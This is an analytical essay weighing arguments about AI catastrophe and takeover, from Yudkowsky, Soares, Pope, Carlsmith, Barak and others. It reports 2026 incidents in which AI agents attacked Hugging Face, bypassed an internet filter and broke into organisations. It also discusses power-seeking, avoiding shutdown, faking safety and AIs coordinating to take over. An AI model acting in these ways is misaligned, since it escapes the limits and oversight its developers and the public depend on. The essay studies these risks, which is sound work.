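Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 per cent, thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to compare AI with computer security. He argues that most human activities aren't like computer security, and that machine learning is so strange that intuitions from any other field are likely to mislead. Pope thinks giving an AI good values is more like raising children, which nobody would recommend approaching with a security mindset.

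Pope's main argument is that training has no adversary. Attackers will adapt to a security measure that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks until it blocks almost none, but the mathematics of training won't change to defeat a method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time. Users do try to trick finished models, but Pope observes that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. People have breaking points too, and a decent person tries to avoid reaching them. An AI that didn't want to be corrupted would do the same, and he expects such an AI to be much easier to build than one that couldn't be corrupted.

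Other critics of the comparison point out that neural networks tolerate random damage better than ordinary programs do. Deleting random parts of a network often does little harm, whereas a single wrong bit can crash a program. But in the experiments with handwritten digits, a network's resistance to random changes was a very poor guide to how it handled changes that someone had chosen.

Pope agrees that an AI with bad values would itself be an adversary. One reply that builds on this is that training searches through a huge number of possible networks for one that scores well, so developers have to choose the score and the training data very carefully before they know what the search will find. The search isn't designed to trick them, but it will still find the flaws in those choices.

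*where does adversarial pressure come from*, a post on LessWrong, replies more generally that a safety plan fails if one of its assumptions is false. The purpose of a learning system is to find out what is true, so the better it learns, the more likely it is to discover which assumptions are false. For instance, developers might remove everything about a dangerous subject from the training data, but a clever enough system could infer from the gap what was removed. A companion post, *training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, applies this to assumptions about training itself, such as the idea that a system trained to predict human writing will come to think like a human.

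These posts don't explain why a system that notices a false assumption would take advantage of it. The system could even warn its developers instead. Whether it takes advantage depends on what it is trying to do, which is the point in dispute.

The overoptimisation experiments support Yudkowsky's side, because the true score eventually fell even though nobody was attacking the system. So does the Hugging Face incident, in which agents looked for weaknesses on their own initiative. In both cases, the systems were under pressure to score well on a flawed measure. Pope's argument holds up better for faults that no such pressure selects for, where a method that works 99 per cent of the time stays that reliable. Even then, if failures were independent, developers who used the method to train 100 powerful systems would probably get at least one bad one.

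### How developers responded to the failures of 2026

In 2026, AI agents failed in ways that did real but limited damage, which gave developers a chance to learn from the failures. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

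On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its task in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

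Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The process of failure and repair partly worked here. Developers looked for causes and changed their methods, and with GPT-6.1 Astra they found the problem before any customer did. But the victim of the worst failure was the one who discovered it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. Whatever OpenAI repaired in August, another agent got past the limits on its internet access within weeks. The two failures may have had different causes, but the first round of fixes didn't prevent all failures of that kind.

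These incidents also can't show whether agents are becoming more reliable, because the total number of runs is unknown. Developers were running far more agents in 2026 than a year earlier, so incidents could have become more frequent even if each agent had become safer.

The pauses show that companies in a race will sometimes stop, at least for some weeks after a public failure. But Coral estimates that building something new robustly would take much longer, adding at least six months to a project that would otherwise take one year.

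## How fragile agents could cause a catastrophe, and when fragility protects us

The failures of 2026 did limited damage, and developers had time to respond. Step 3 of the argument is that powerful agents could do irreversible harm, so we need to explain how a failure could grow that far. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which something goes wrong with an AI system or its use, this has serious real-world effects, the effects spread, nobody manages to stop them, and society can't recover.

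The chance that the whole chain happens is the product of the chances of its links, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened. If five links each have a 50 per cent chance, the chain has a 3 per cent chance, but if each has a 90 per cent chance, the chain has a 59 per cent chance. People who disagree moderately about each link can therefore disagree much more about the outcome. Several different chains could also end in catastrophe, and breaking one leaves the others intact.

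### An accident in systems that society depends on

Suppose power companies, banks and hospitals hand their routine decisions to agents, most of them built on the same two or three models. One winter, a rare combination of weather and equipment faults produces readings unlike any in the models' training data. Copies of a model tend to fail on the same cases, so the agents at 20 power companies make the same bad decision within an hour. The resulting blackout stops payments, fuel pumps and the phone network that engineers need to coordinate repairs. Staff who haven't run the grid by hand for years try to take over. If they can't restore power before food and clean water run short, a great many people die.

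This doesn't require an agent with bad aims, or even a very capable one. The early steps are plausible, given how agents behave when conditions change. It is much less clear that society would struggle to recover from the disruption. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. A malfunctioning agent also doesn't resist repair, so people can switch it off and go back to older methods if they have kept them.

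The most likely result is therefore a terrible accident that society survives. Identical agents would make the accident worse, mainly because no unaffected region would be left to help the others. Catastrophe could also come slowly, without a sudden disaster, if people hand over so many decisions that they eventually lose the means to take them back. It is doubtful that this loss would be permanent, since people who merely delegate can often change their minds.

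### Misuse after safeguards fail

In the second route, the model does what its user wants, and only its safeguards lack robustness. Suppose a model knows enough to help someone make a weapon that could kill millions. Somebody who wants such a weapon gets past the safeguards, or downloads a model that has none, and follows its advice. The attack succeeds, and the authorities can't contain the harm.

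The best safeguards have withstood large sets of fixed attacks, but attackers who adapt have broken many others. Suppose 1,000 people a year look for this kind of help and the safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, so ten people get it. If each of the ten has a 1 per cent chance of making and using the weapon, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 10 per cent. If each has a 0.01 per cent chance, the chance of at least one attack falls to about 0.1 per cent.

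These figures are made up, but they show how much depends on whether advice is enough. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and it is hard to know how far a model can make up for a lack of them. This is probably the most doubtful link. The model's own mistakes offer only some protection, because the user can check its answers, ask again and correct errors it would have made alone.

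### Aims that fail while skills survive

In the third route, a system behaves well throughout training and testing, so its developers give it more authority. It then has options it never had in training. Its aims turn out to differ from the intended ones, as in goal misgeneralisation, but it remains just as skilful. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any aim, so the system tries to acquire resources, avoid shutdown and stop people from interfering, and eventually it succeeds.

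Sienicki and Sienicki caution that not every capable AI must seek power, since that depends on the system and its constraints. But one that did would work against recovery, unlike a broken power grid, which makes power-seeking the most direct route to irreversible harm. For this to happen, though, a change in conditions would have to disrupt the system's aims but leave its skills intact. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun shows that this is possible in a simple game, but outwitting people who are trying to stop you is a much harder test of skill.

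### Would a rogue AI be too fragile to succeed?

The more fragile we think new agents are, the less we should expect a hostile or malfunctioning one to take control from humanity, because it should be fragile too. Taking control would be a very long task, in conditions its training hadn't covered, against opponents who adapt. Suppose it took 10,000 steps, and the AI got each one right 99.9 per cent of the time. If a single mistake ruined the plan, its chance of success would be about one in 22,000.

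This is a strong objection to the third route, but it doesn't apply to accidents and applies only a little to misuse. It depends on the AI being unable to repair its mistakes and on people noticing them in time. Even a plan that collapses halfway could kill a very large number of people.

The main reply is that skills and aims aren't equally fragile. Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky on this in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." If the shop agent expects a delivery on Tuesday and the lorry comes on Thursday, the agent has evidence that it was wrong. But if it has learned to buy from the cheapest supplier instead of the approved one, everything may go exactly as it predicts. Only the owner can correct that, and she has to notice it first.

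Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, developed this argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He thinks many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so systems that learn from different tasks should end up with similar general abilities. But a system could use these abilities for many different aims, and he sees no comparable force pulling its aims towards the ones its developers want. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour will not, which he calls a "sharp left turn".

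His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants and produced creatures who enjoyed food and sex. Their descendants became clever enough to land on the Moon, but they also invented contraception. They could understand what selection had "trained" them for, but they didn't adopt it as their aim.

Soares also thinks that greater ability would undermine some of the good behaviour. Suppose developers train an AI to let certain characters remove it from a video game, hoping it will learn to accept being shut down. Once it can see that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its aims, it has a reason to abandon the habit. He says he is summarising his position rather than fully arguing for it.

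Barnett and Gillen (2024) make a more detailed case in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. They consider AIs that could carry out scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, and the obstacles will be varied and new, so an AI that had only memorised a procedure would get stuck. To succeed, an AI has to work out new strategies as it goes and judge them by whether they still lead to the intended result. Barnett and Gillen conclude that such an AI must be capable of pursuing outcomes persistently.

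This answers part of the objection. An AI that failed at the first unexpected obstacle couldn't do the work that people want powerful AI for, so developers would keep improving it until it could handle such obstacles. An AI with the wrong aims could treat an attempt to stop it as another obstacle. Barnett and Gillen also argue that training on behaviour specifies aims very imprecisely, and that an AI doing new science has to keep learning, which changes the conditions it operates in. They are fairly confident of most of their individual claims, but they think some sections probably contain mistakes that could plausibly change their conclusions dramatically.

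### How far skills and aims really differ

Experience can correct only the mistakes that come up. KataGo played a vast number of games in training and still had a weakness that amateurs could exploit. Byrnes adds that AI developers can judge success perfectly in chess, formal proofs and programming problems that come with tests, but not in military strategy, law or running a business. A takeover would rely heavily on skills of the second kind. An AI could get some practice at them from ordinary work with people, but practising the takeover itself would risk revealing the plan.

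Byrnes doesn't find this very reassuring. Mathematicians built modern mathematics without software to check their proofs, largely by judging whether ideas made sense. An AI with similarly good judgement could go far beyond its training without constant feedback. It would also create new options for itself, as people did when they invented contraception. Its aims would then have to work in conditions outside its training.

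The claim that nothing comparable corrects aims is more controversial. Millidge (2024) argues nearly the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Judging a result is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models are often small additions to much larger networks. People write constantly about what they value, so language models have plenty to learn from. A cautious system can also treat any outcome whose value it is unsure of as bad, but it has no such simple way to handle uncertainty about how the world works.

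Millidge makes a good case that capable AIs will understand human values, but a weaker one that they will act on them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. Millidge also accepts that a system could exploit a reward model's weak points, and that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent. Soares had already said that we can learn little about how hard alignment is from an AI's good answers to moral questions, since people can understand evolution without adopting its "goal".

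*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that training favours simple rules, and that this helps an AI stay clever in new conditions more than it helps it stay well behaved. There is some experimental evidence on the second half of this claim. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model extra training on documents intended to make its behaviour better or worse. The two kinds of document had different effects in tests that resembled the training, but the difference largely disappeared in more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. This suggests that good behaviour can be shallow, but the bad influence faded too. OpenAI presents the results as early and hopes other versions of the method will last better.

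The analogy with evolution is also imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can watch an AI's behaviour, anticipate problems and change the training. Soares concedes that this gives them a better chance. Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, thinks the dispute depends partly on how much an AI learns on its own and how much people supervise it.

Skills probably do tend to be more robust than aims when training rewards success and rarely distinguishes the intended aim from its rivals. But the reply to the objection also requires the AI's skills to be robust enough for a takeover, and its aims to fail without anyone seeing earlier signs. Soares admits it is inconvenient that he expects little new evidence to persuade sceptics before it is too late. This makes his claim hard to test, though it doesn't make him wrong.

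### The "hot mess" view

Another possibility is that capable AIs won't pursue any aim consistently, good or bad. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) proposes that smarter things tend to be less coherent, meaning their behaviour is harder to explain by a single set of goals. In a small survey, five people ranked 60 living things, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the smarter ones were ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot.

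Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on AI models directly. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

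The erratic shop agent and the consistent one each get about 80 per cent of invoices right, but they differ sharply on this measure if a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance of getting each invoice right | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Always gets the same 20% of invoices wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |

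For software tasks, Hägele and colleagues applied this calculation to the tests that a model's code had to pass. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a related formula based on probabilities. The models were all from 2025 and included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

Error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about as accurate. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

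The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

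This is why the hot mess view predicts accidents more than deliberate takeover. In a takeover, the same wrong aim would have to guide thousands of decisions. An AI that makes different errors each time would tend to undermine its own plan, but it could easily ruin something important. The researchers' blog post on the study gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, quotes this passage and disputes the reasoning behind it.

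One problem is that error-incoherence measures the *share* of error that is inconsistent, not the total amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and almost no bias would be extremely incoherent by this measure, but it would nearly always achieve its goal. Another objection in the critique is that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. In a reply, the researchers' side accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligent AI, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

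The study also leaves a gap because it compares separate attempts and, according to the reply, didn't examine whether errors within a single attempt are related. If an agent picked a different bad aim on each of 30 attempts and pursued each one skilfully to the end, its errors would be highly inconsistent across attempts, but each attempt could be dangerous.

An AI may also not need to be very coherent to cause a catastrophe. A reader of Sohl-Dickstein's post pointed out that his argument seems to assume that only a more coherent agent can harm another. People are often incoherent, yet they have wiped out many species. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. Sohl-Dickstein himself noted that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it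 applies coherently. If ability rises tenfold while that share falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the system becomes four times as effective.

Averaging several answers can also reduce incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They note that this is impractical for actions in the real world, which an agent often can't undo. But an AI could average its answers while planning.

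Finally, the study leaves out the failure that has caused the most trouble in practice, a gap between what training rewards and what people want. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no significant gap of this kind, but they worry that where one exists, it would come to dominate the errors as models improve. The Hugging Face attack fits that worry better than the hot mess view, since hundreds of agents worked towards the same unauthorised end. The study is good evidence that the models of 2025 became less predictable the longer they worked, but much weaker evidence that a more capable model with a badly chosen goal would lose track of that goal.

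### Does safety work only postpone failure?

Fragility protects people when a harmful plan needs many things to go right, and when the plan fails early enough for people to notice and survive. It doesn't protect them when a malfunction alone does the damage. If early failures protect people, making agents more robust could remove that protection. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) suggested that safety engineering could at best delay the problems. In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that the delay could even make things worse.

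They compare AI to a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will make her fall from higher up, so giving it to her would be wrong. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises.

1. A safety failure will happen. (They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
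3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we take safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't take the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't later become more dangerous. Cappelen and his colleagues present it partly as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

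An optimist can argue that safety work might prevent a failure altogether, not only delay it. Suppose the harm from a first failure doubles every year. Without safety work, the failure comes in year three and kills 40,000 people. With safety work, it comes in year six and kills 320,000. But if safety work also reduces the chance of a failure ever happening to 10 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 32,000, which is lower than without safety work.

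Cappelen and his colleagues doubt that safety can improve that much. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Precision also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as a dart is harder to aim at a smaller target, while doing damage takes no precision. Even if an AI's power to protect kept pace with its power to harm, the balance between them would fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be disastrous.

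A second reply is to accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, which challenges the second premise. Cappelen and his colleagues answer that limiting damage runs into the same obstacles, and that some harm, such as death, can't be undone. Such measures may also delay the first failure. They do agree that handholds fixed to the rock could be a good idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell.

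Other replies look beyond the first failure. People might learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe. And if catastrophe is inevitable, it would still be right to prevent smaller disasters before it. Cappelen and his colleagues respond that if safety measures make one climb worse, they will make the next one worse too. They consider the benefits too speculative to rely on. They also find it implausible that catastrophe is inevitable, and add that AI that seems safe could attract more money and so bring the catastrophe sooner. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough fall would end all climbing for good.

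The first premise is still the weakest. Imperfect safeguards make failure almost certain only if people keep taking the risk for long enough. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of a failure would take nearly 700 years to reach 50 per cent. A delay that long would be very valuable, and people could use it to find better safeguards or decide to stop making AI more powerful.

The third premise is true of only some safety measures. A spending limit restricts the shop agent's power from the start. Monitoring that reveals near misses lets people learn before any failure causes 10,000 deaths. The argument is most convincing for measures that remove small, visible failures but leave the causes of larger ones in place. If an update stops the shop agent from ordering too much oat milk but not from believing a skilled fraudster, the owner may trust it with more money, and the fraudster can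 then steal more.

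## Whether the first powerful systems must work without a failed trial

If an AI failure killed 10,000 people, the survivors could look for the cause and try to fix it. Step 4 of the argument is about conditions that nobody can test beforehand, above all an AI having the real means to take control. If such an AI has the wrong aims, there may be no survivors to learn from the failure.

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and he traced most of the danger to the need to succeed on the first try. He thinks people could work out how to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, if they had a hundred years and could try again after every failure. But he expects them to have one try and little time. He thinks that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be too. He would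 settle for a powerful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, puts the dividing line between before and after at the point where one or more AIs could kill everyone if they preferred to. The argument has four premises.

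1. Developers must align an AI, which means giving it aims that are safe for people, before it can overpower humanity or resist correction.
2. The AI must still behave well once it can overpower humanity.
3. Nobody can test this in advance, because an AI that really can overpower humanity is already across the line.
4. Theories about how a complicated system will behave often fail when people first rely on them in very different conditions.

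They illustrate the problem of testing with an example from Soares's earlier essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. As a test, you first make him mock dictator of your town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople were watching him, and they could have beaten him up or refused him the real job. He never had an army he could send to frighten parliament, so you have learned little about what he would do with one.

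The limits on average error from the shop example don't rule out a catastrophe here. Real chances to take control may be too rare to affect the average, but a single error in one of them could be impossible to recover from.

Developers could try to fake the opportunity, for example by convincing an AI that it has a weapon that could kill its operators and training it not to use the weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI that is easy enough to fool. Hearing that you have a weapon is also different from building one yourself and understanding it in detail.

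Researchers might instead look inside the AI. With a good enough theory of how AIs think, they could predict what state an AI would enter if it had real power, and create nearly the same state in the laboratory. But their only evidence that the two states are alike would be the theory, which nobody would have tested on an AI with real power. The AI may also change a great deal as it becomes more capable, or build successors that work differently inside.

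Even a very successful theory can fail in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's laws, which have passed a thousand kinds of test, and want to go ahead. The delivery would fail because the laws break down at very high speeds. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator would need a lot of courage to refuse permission because of them.

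The story shows that a large body of evidence can mislead, but not how often this happens. Soares points out in his earlier essay that the same laws are good enough to put a satellite into orbit, so he argues for giving the first powerful AI the smallest task that would make a difference. People need to know whether an AI with real power is more like the satellite or the interstellar delivery, and they can't learn that from the analogy.

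Yudkowsky's 2022 list adds that some problems may appear only in very capable AIs, which is a further reason for pessimism. One such problem is an AI deliberately making itself look safer than it is. If this problem appears neither unusually early nor unusually late, about half of the problems will first appear after AIs have begun to deceive. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in weaker systems, but they would have to foresee all of them, produce them in a realistic form, and find solutions that still worked on stronger systems.

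### What has to go right the first time

People often conflate several claims when they talk about a first critical try. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith 2024) separates them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, starts with a bottle of water. Taking a sip is a critical try on the assumption that the water isn't poisoned, because if you are wrong, you won't get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because the water is almost certainly fine, and the lack of a second chance matters only if failure is reasonably likely.

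If a failure is never acceptable, people must by definition avoid it the first time and every time after, whether or not it involves AI. People can still learn from non-fatal failures. For example, developers might catch an AI attempting to take over, stop it and study what went wrong.

People do sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that we won't get enough of this practice with AI. That is a separate claim, and the lack of a second chance doesn't prove it.

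"Getting it right" can also suggest that the outcome depends on the developers' skill, when it may not. Suppose scientists planning an experiment near a supervolcano think there is a 10 per cent chance that it will cause an eruption. The experiment may be safe however they do it, and seem risky only because they don't know that. Similarly, perhaps training does not tend to produce AIs that fake good behaviour to gain power later. In both cases, it would still be reckless to go ahead without knowing.

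An AI's ability to take over matters because once it has that ability, people's safety depends on what it chooses to do. Until then, an attempt would fail, so people are safe from a takeover even if the AI has bad aims.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

AIs have a decisive strategic advantage if an attempt by them to take control from humanity would succeed. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of this advantage, each with its own first critical try.

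| Kind | What would be enough for a takeover | Whether people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without help from other AIs | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs that are able to work together do so | Harder, but people could rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, or stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power within a short period, without working together | Harder still, because stopping them from coordinating isn't enough |
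| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a long period, without working together | Easier than over a short period, because people have more time to notice and correct each attempt |

Carlsmith roughly counts copies of a model as one agent if they all work towards the same outcome. A million copies of one AI with a shared aim could therefore have a unilateral advantage. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent ever has one, by spreading power widely and improving defences as AI improves. This would be difficult if one AI could gain power very quickly by improving or copying itself.

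People may need AIs to protect them from other AIs. If only a superhuman security system can stop a superhuman hacker, the two may be able to do things neither could do alone if they cooperate. Carlsmith suggests relying partly on programs that aren't agents and on tools whose behaviour people can verify. Developers could also deny AIs the private channels they would need to plan together. Even so, he expects some set of AIs to eventually have a coordination advantage if development continues unabated.

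The Hugging Face attack is a reason to take this concern seriously, because supposedly isolated agents coordinated, although they were far from able to take over the world.

AIs that can't communicate might still act at the same time. A war or a natural disaster could make seizing power more promising for many of them at once. If one AI made a visible attempt, others might follow because they expected it to succeed, or because its failure could lead to tighter controls on them.

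There may also be no clear moment when AIs gain any of these advantages. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, so there might be a series of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last. People wouldn't necessarily know when the first critical try was happening, and surviving it wouldn't protect them from a more powerful AI the next year.

### Whether gradual progress gives more chances

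Many critics of Yudkowsky and Soares think this gradual rise makes a great difference. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of their book in Asterisk magazine, Collier argues that people will have more than one chance if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She thinks the claim that they have only one depends on a hidden assumption that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything. She finds this hard to believe unless AI makes a sudden jump. She also points out that AI has already spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, where Yudkowsky once predicted it would spend almost none.

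In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, describes what the gradual path might look like. He replaces the single Bob with many generations of Bobs. The early ones do short programming jobs. Later ones work for days and then for months, manage teams of other Bobs, and perhaps become the real mayor of a town and then the governor of a province. For a Bob to surprise everyone by turning into a tyrant, all the earlier ones would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

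Barak doubts that an AI model would want only to take over the world, care about the success of later, more capable models as if it were its own, and wait quietly for one many generations later to act. He thinks it far more likely that a tendency to pursue hidden aims would appear in smaller ways first. If alignment is failing, he expects the harm from AI to grow roughly exponentially, with many bad outcomes before one that could kill everyone.

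For example, if the worst accident one year did £1 million of damage and that figure grew tenfold each year, people would see five more accidents before one that did £1 trillion of damage. Barak doesn't promise that they would respond well. They might explain each failure away and end in disaster, but they would have had many chances to prevent it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar case in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of moving between the two claims. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and they can't yet meet existing standards for understanding neural networks. Christiano also sees no reason why training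 would have to carry over from a weak AI to a vastly stronger one in a single leap, since developers can keep training an AI as it improves.

He has a good answer to the argument that deception will hide half of the problems. Researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they fail to solve it, people lose regardless of the hidden problems. If they solve it, the other problems are no longer hidden. Deception is therefore one very important problem, but it doesn't also make each later problem harder.

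Christiano is less hopeful that developers will use what they could learn. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to. But a company can probably build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, so it might not be forced to solve alignment until it is too late.

### A chain of slightly better AIs

Another essay from 2025, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, suggests a way to use gradual progress. Developers start with AIs that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a person 12 months. They ask these AIs to build a successor that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That successor builds another that can also be trusted with work in fields such as diplomacy, and the process continues. Neither the developers nor the AIs ever have to align an AI much more capable than themselves.

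An AI that can do only 12-month tasks may still be able to judge work on 24-month ones. One proposal is to have many copies of the AI check different parts of the work. The AIs could also train their successor to forecast past events without showing it the true outcomes. Because they know the outcomes, they could tell whether a forecast was right even though they couldn't have made it themselves.

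One of the essay's replies to the before-and-after argument uses a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in charge even when given absolute power. Most people would fail this test, including many decent ones. But an AI early in the chain doesn't need to pass, because nobody gives it absolute power. It may be able to seize power, but it would have to disobey instructions during a research task much like those in its training. The author thinks an AI that had learned to follow instructions reasonably well probably wouldn't do that.

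This is better than simply giving Bob an army, but every handover has to succeed. Suppose there are 50 handovers, each with a 99 per cent chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and one untrustworthy successor makes all the later ones untrustworthy too. The chance that the last AI is trustworthy is then 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. If the AIs notice and repair nine in ten of their mistakes in time, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. As with long tasks, a lot depends on how well the AIs correct errors.

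A commenter on the essay doubts that they could. Tests can often reveal whether an AI has cheated when writing a program, but it is much harder to judge whether a change to a successor has made it more obedient or only better at escaping oversight. The author replies that slightly weaker AIs would do the judging, and that people need to align only the first of them. People would still have to judge the first AI's alignment work themselves, without known correct answers to check it against.

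### The replies to gradualism

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that the gap that matters is between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them. Even if AI moves smoothly from one side to the other, he argued, developers still need methods that work on both.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, makes the same point with an asteroid in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Suppose astronomers discover one heading for Earth so late that people have only one chance to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and a good deal of relevant experience, but a miss would still kill everyone, even if the mission closely resembled earlier ones. Harms says that work on today's AIs is *insufficient* rather than irrelevant, because failures with weaker AIs are practice at a related and probably easier problem. He adds that the story in the book deliberately features AIs that can't improve themselves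 very much, to show that the argument doesn't depend on AIs suddenly becoming far more capable.

Byrnes likewise thinks the speed of progress doesn't matter here. He expects that, however slowly it happens, the world will eventually contain millions of very capable AIs that can coordinate and invent new technologies, and he can't see how a safe laboratory test could resemble that. He compares gradual testing to checking whether a nuclear bomb will set fire to the atmosphere by first exploding one with a tenth of its power, then one with a fifth.

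Harms is right that several attempts at a weaker target aren't several attempts at the final one, so Collier's conclusion doesn't follow as she states it. But people who had deflected a hundred smaller asteroids would have good reason to be confident about the large one. The bomb comparison is convincing only if each test shows only whether the sky caught fire. Physicists could also measure how close each explosion came to doing so and compare the results with their calculations, which is the kind of testing Byrnes himself recommends.

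### The premise in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Barak accepts that AIs may one day be so deeply involved in running the world that they could cause human extinction if they all turned malicious at once, and Harms accepts that people can learn a lot before then. They disagree about whether the behaviour of AIs that couldn't take over predicts the behaviour of AIs that could.

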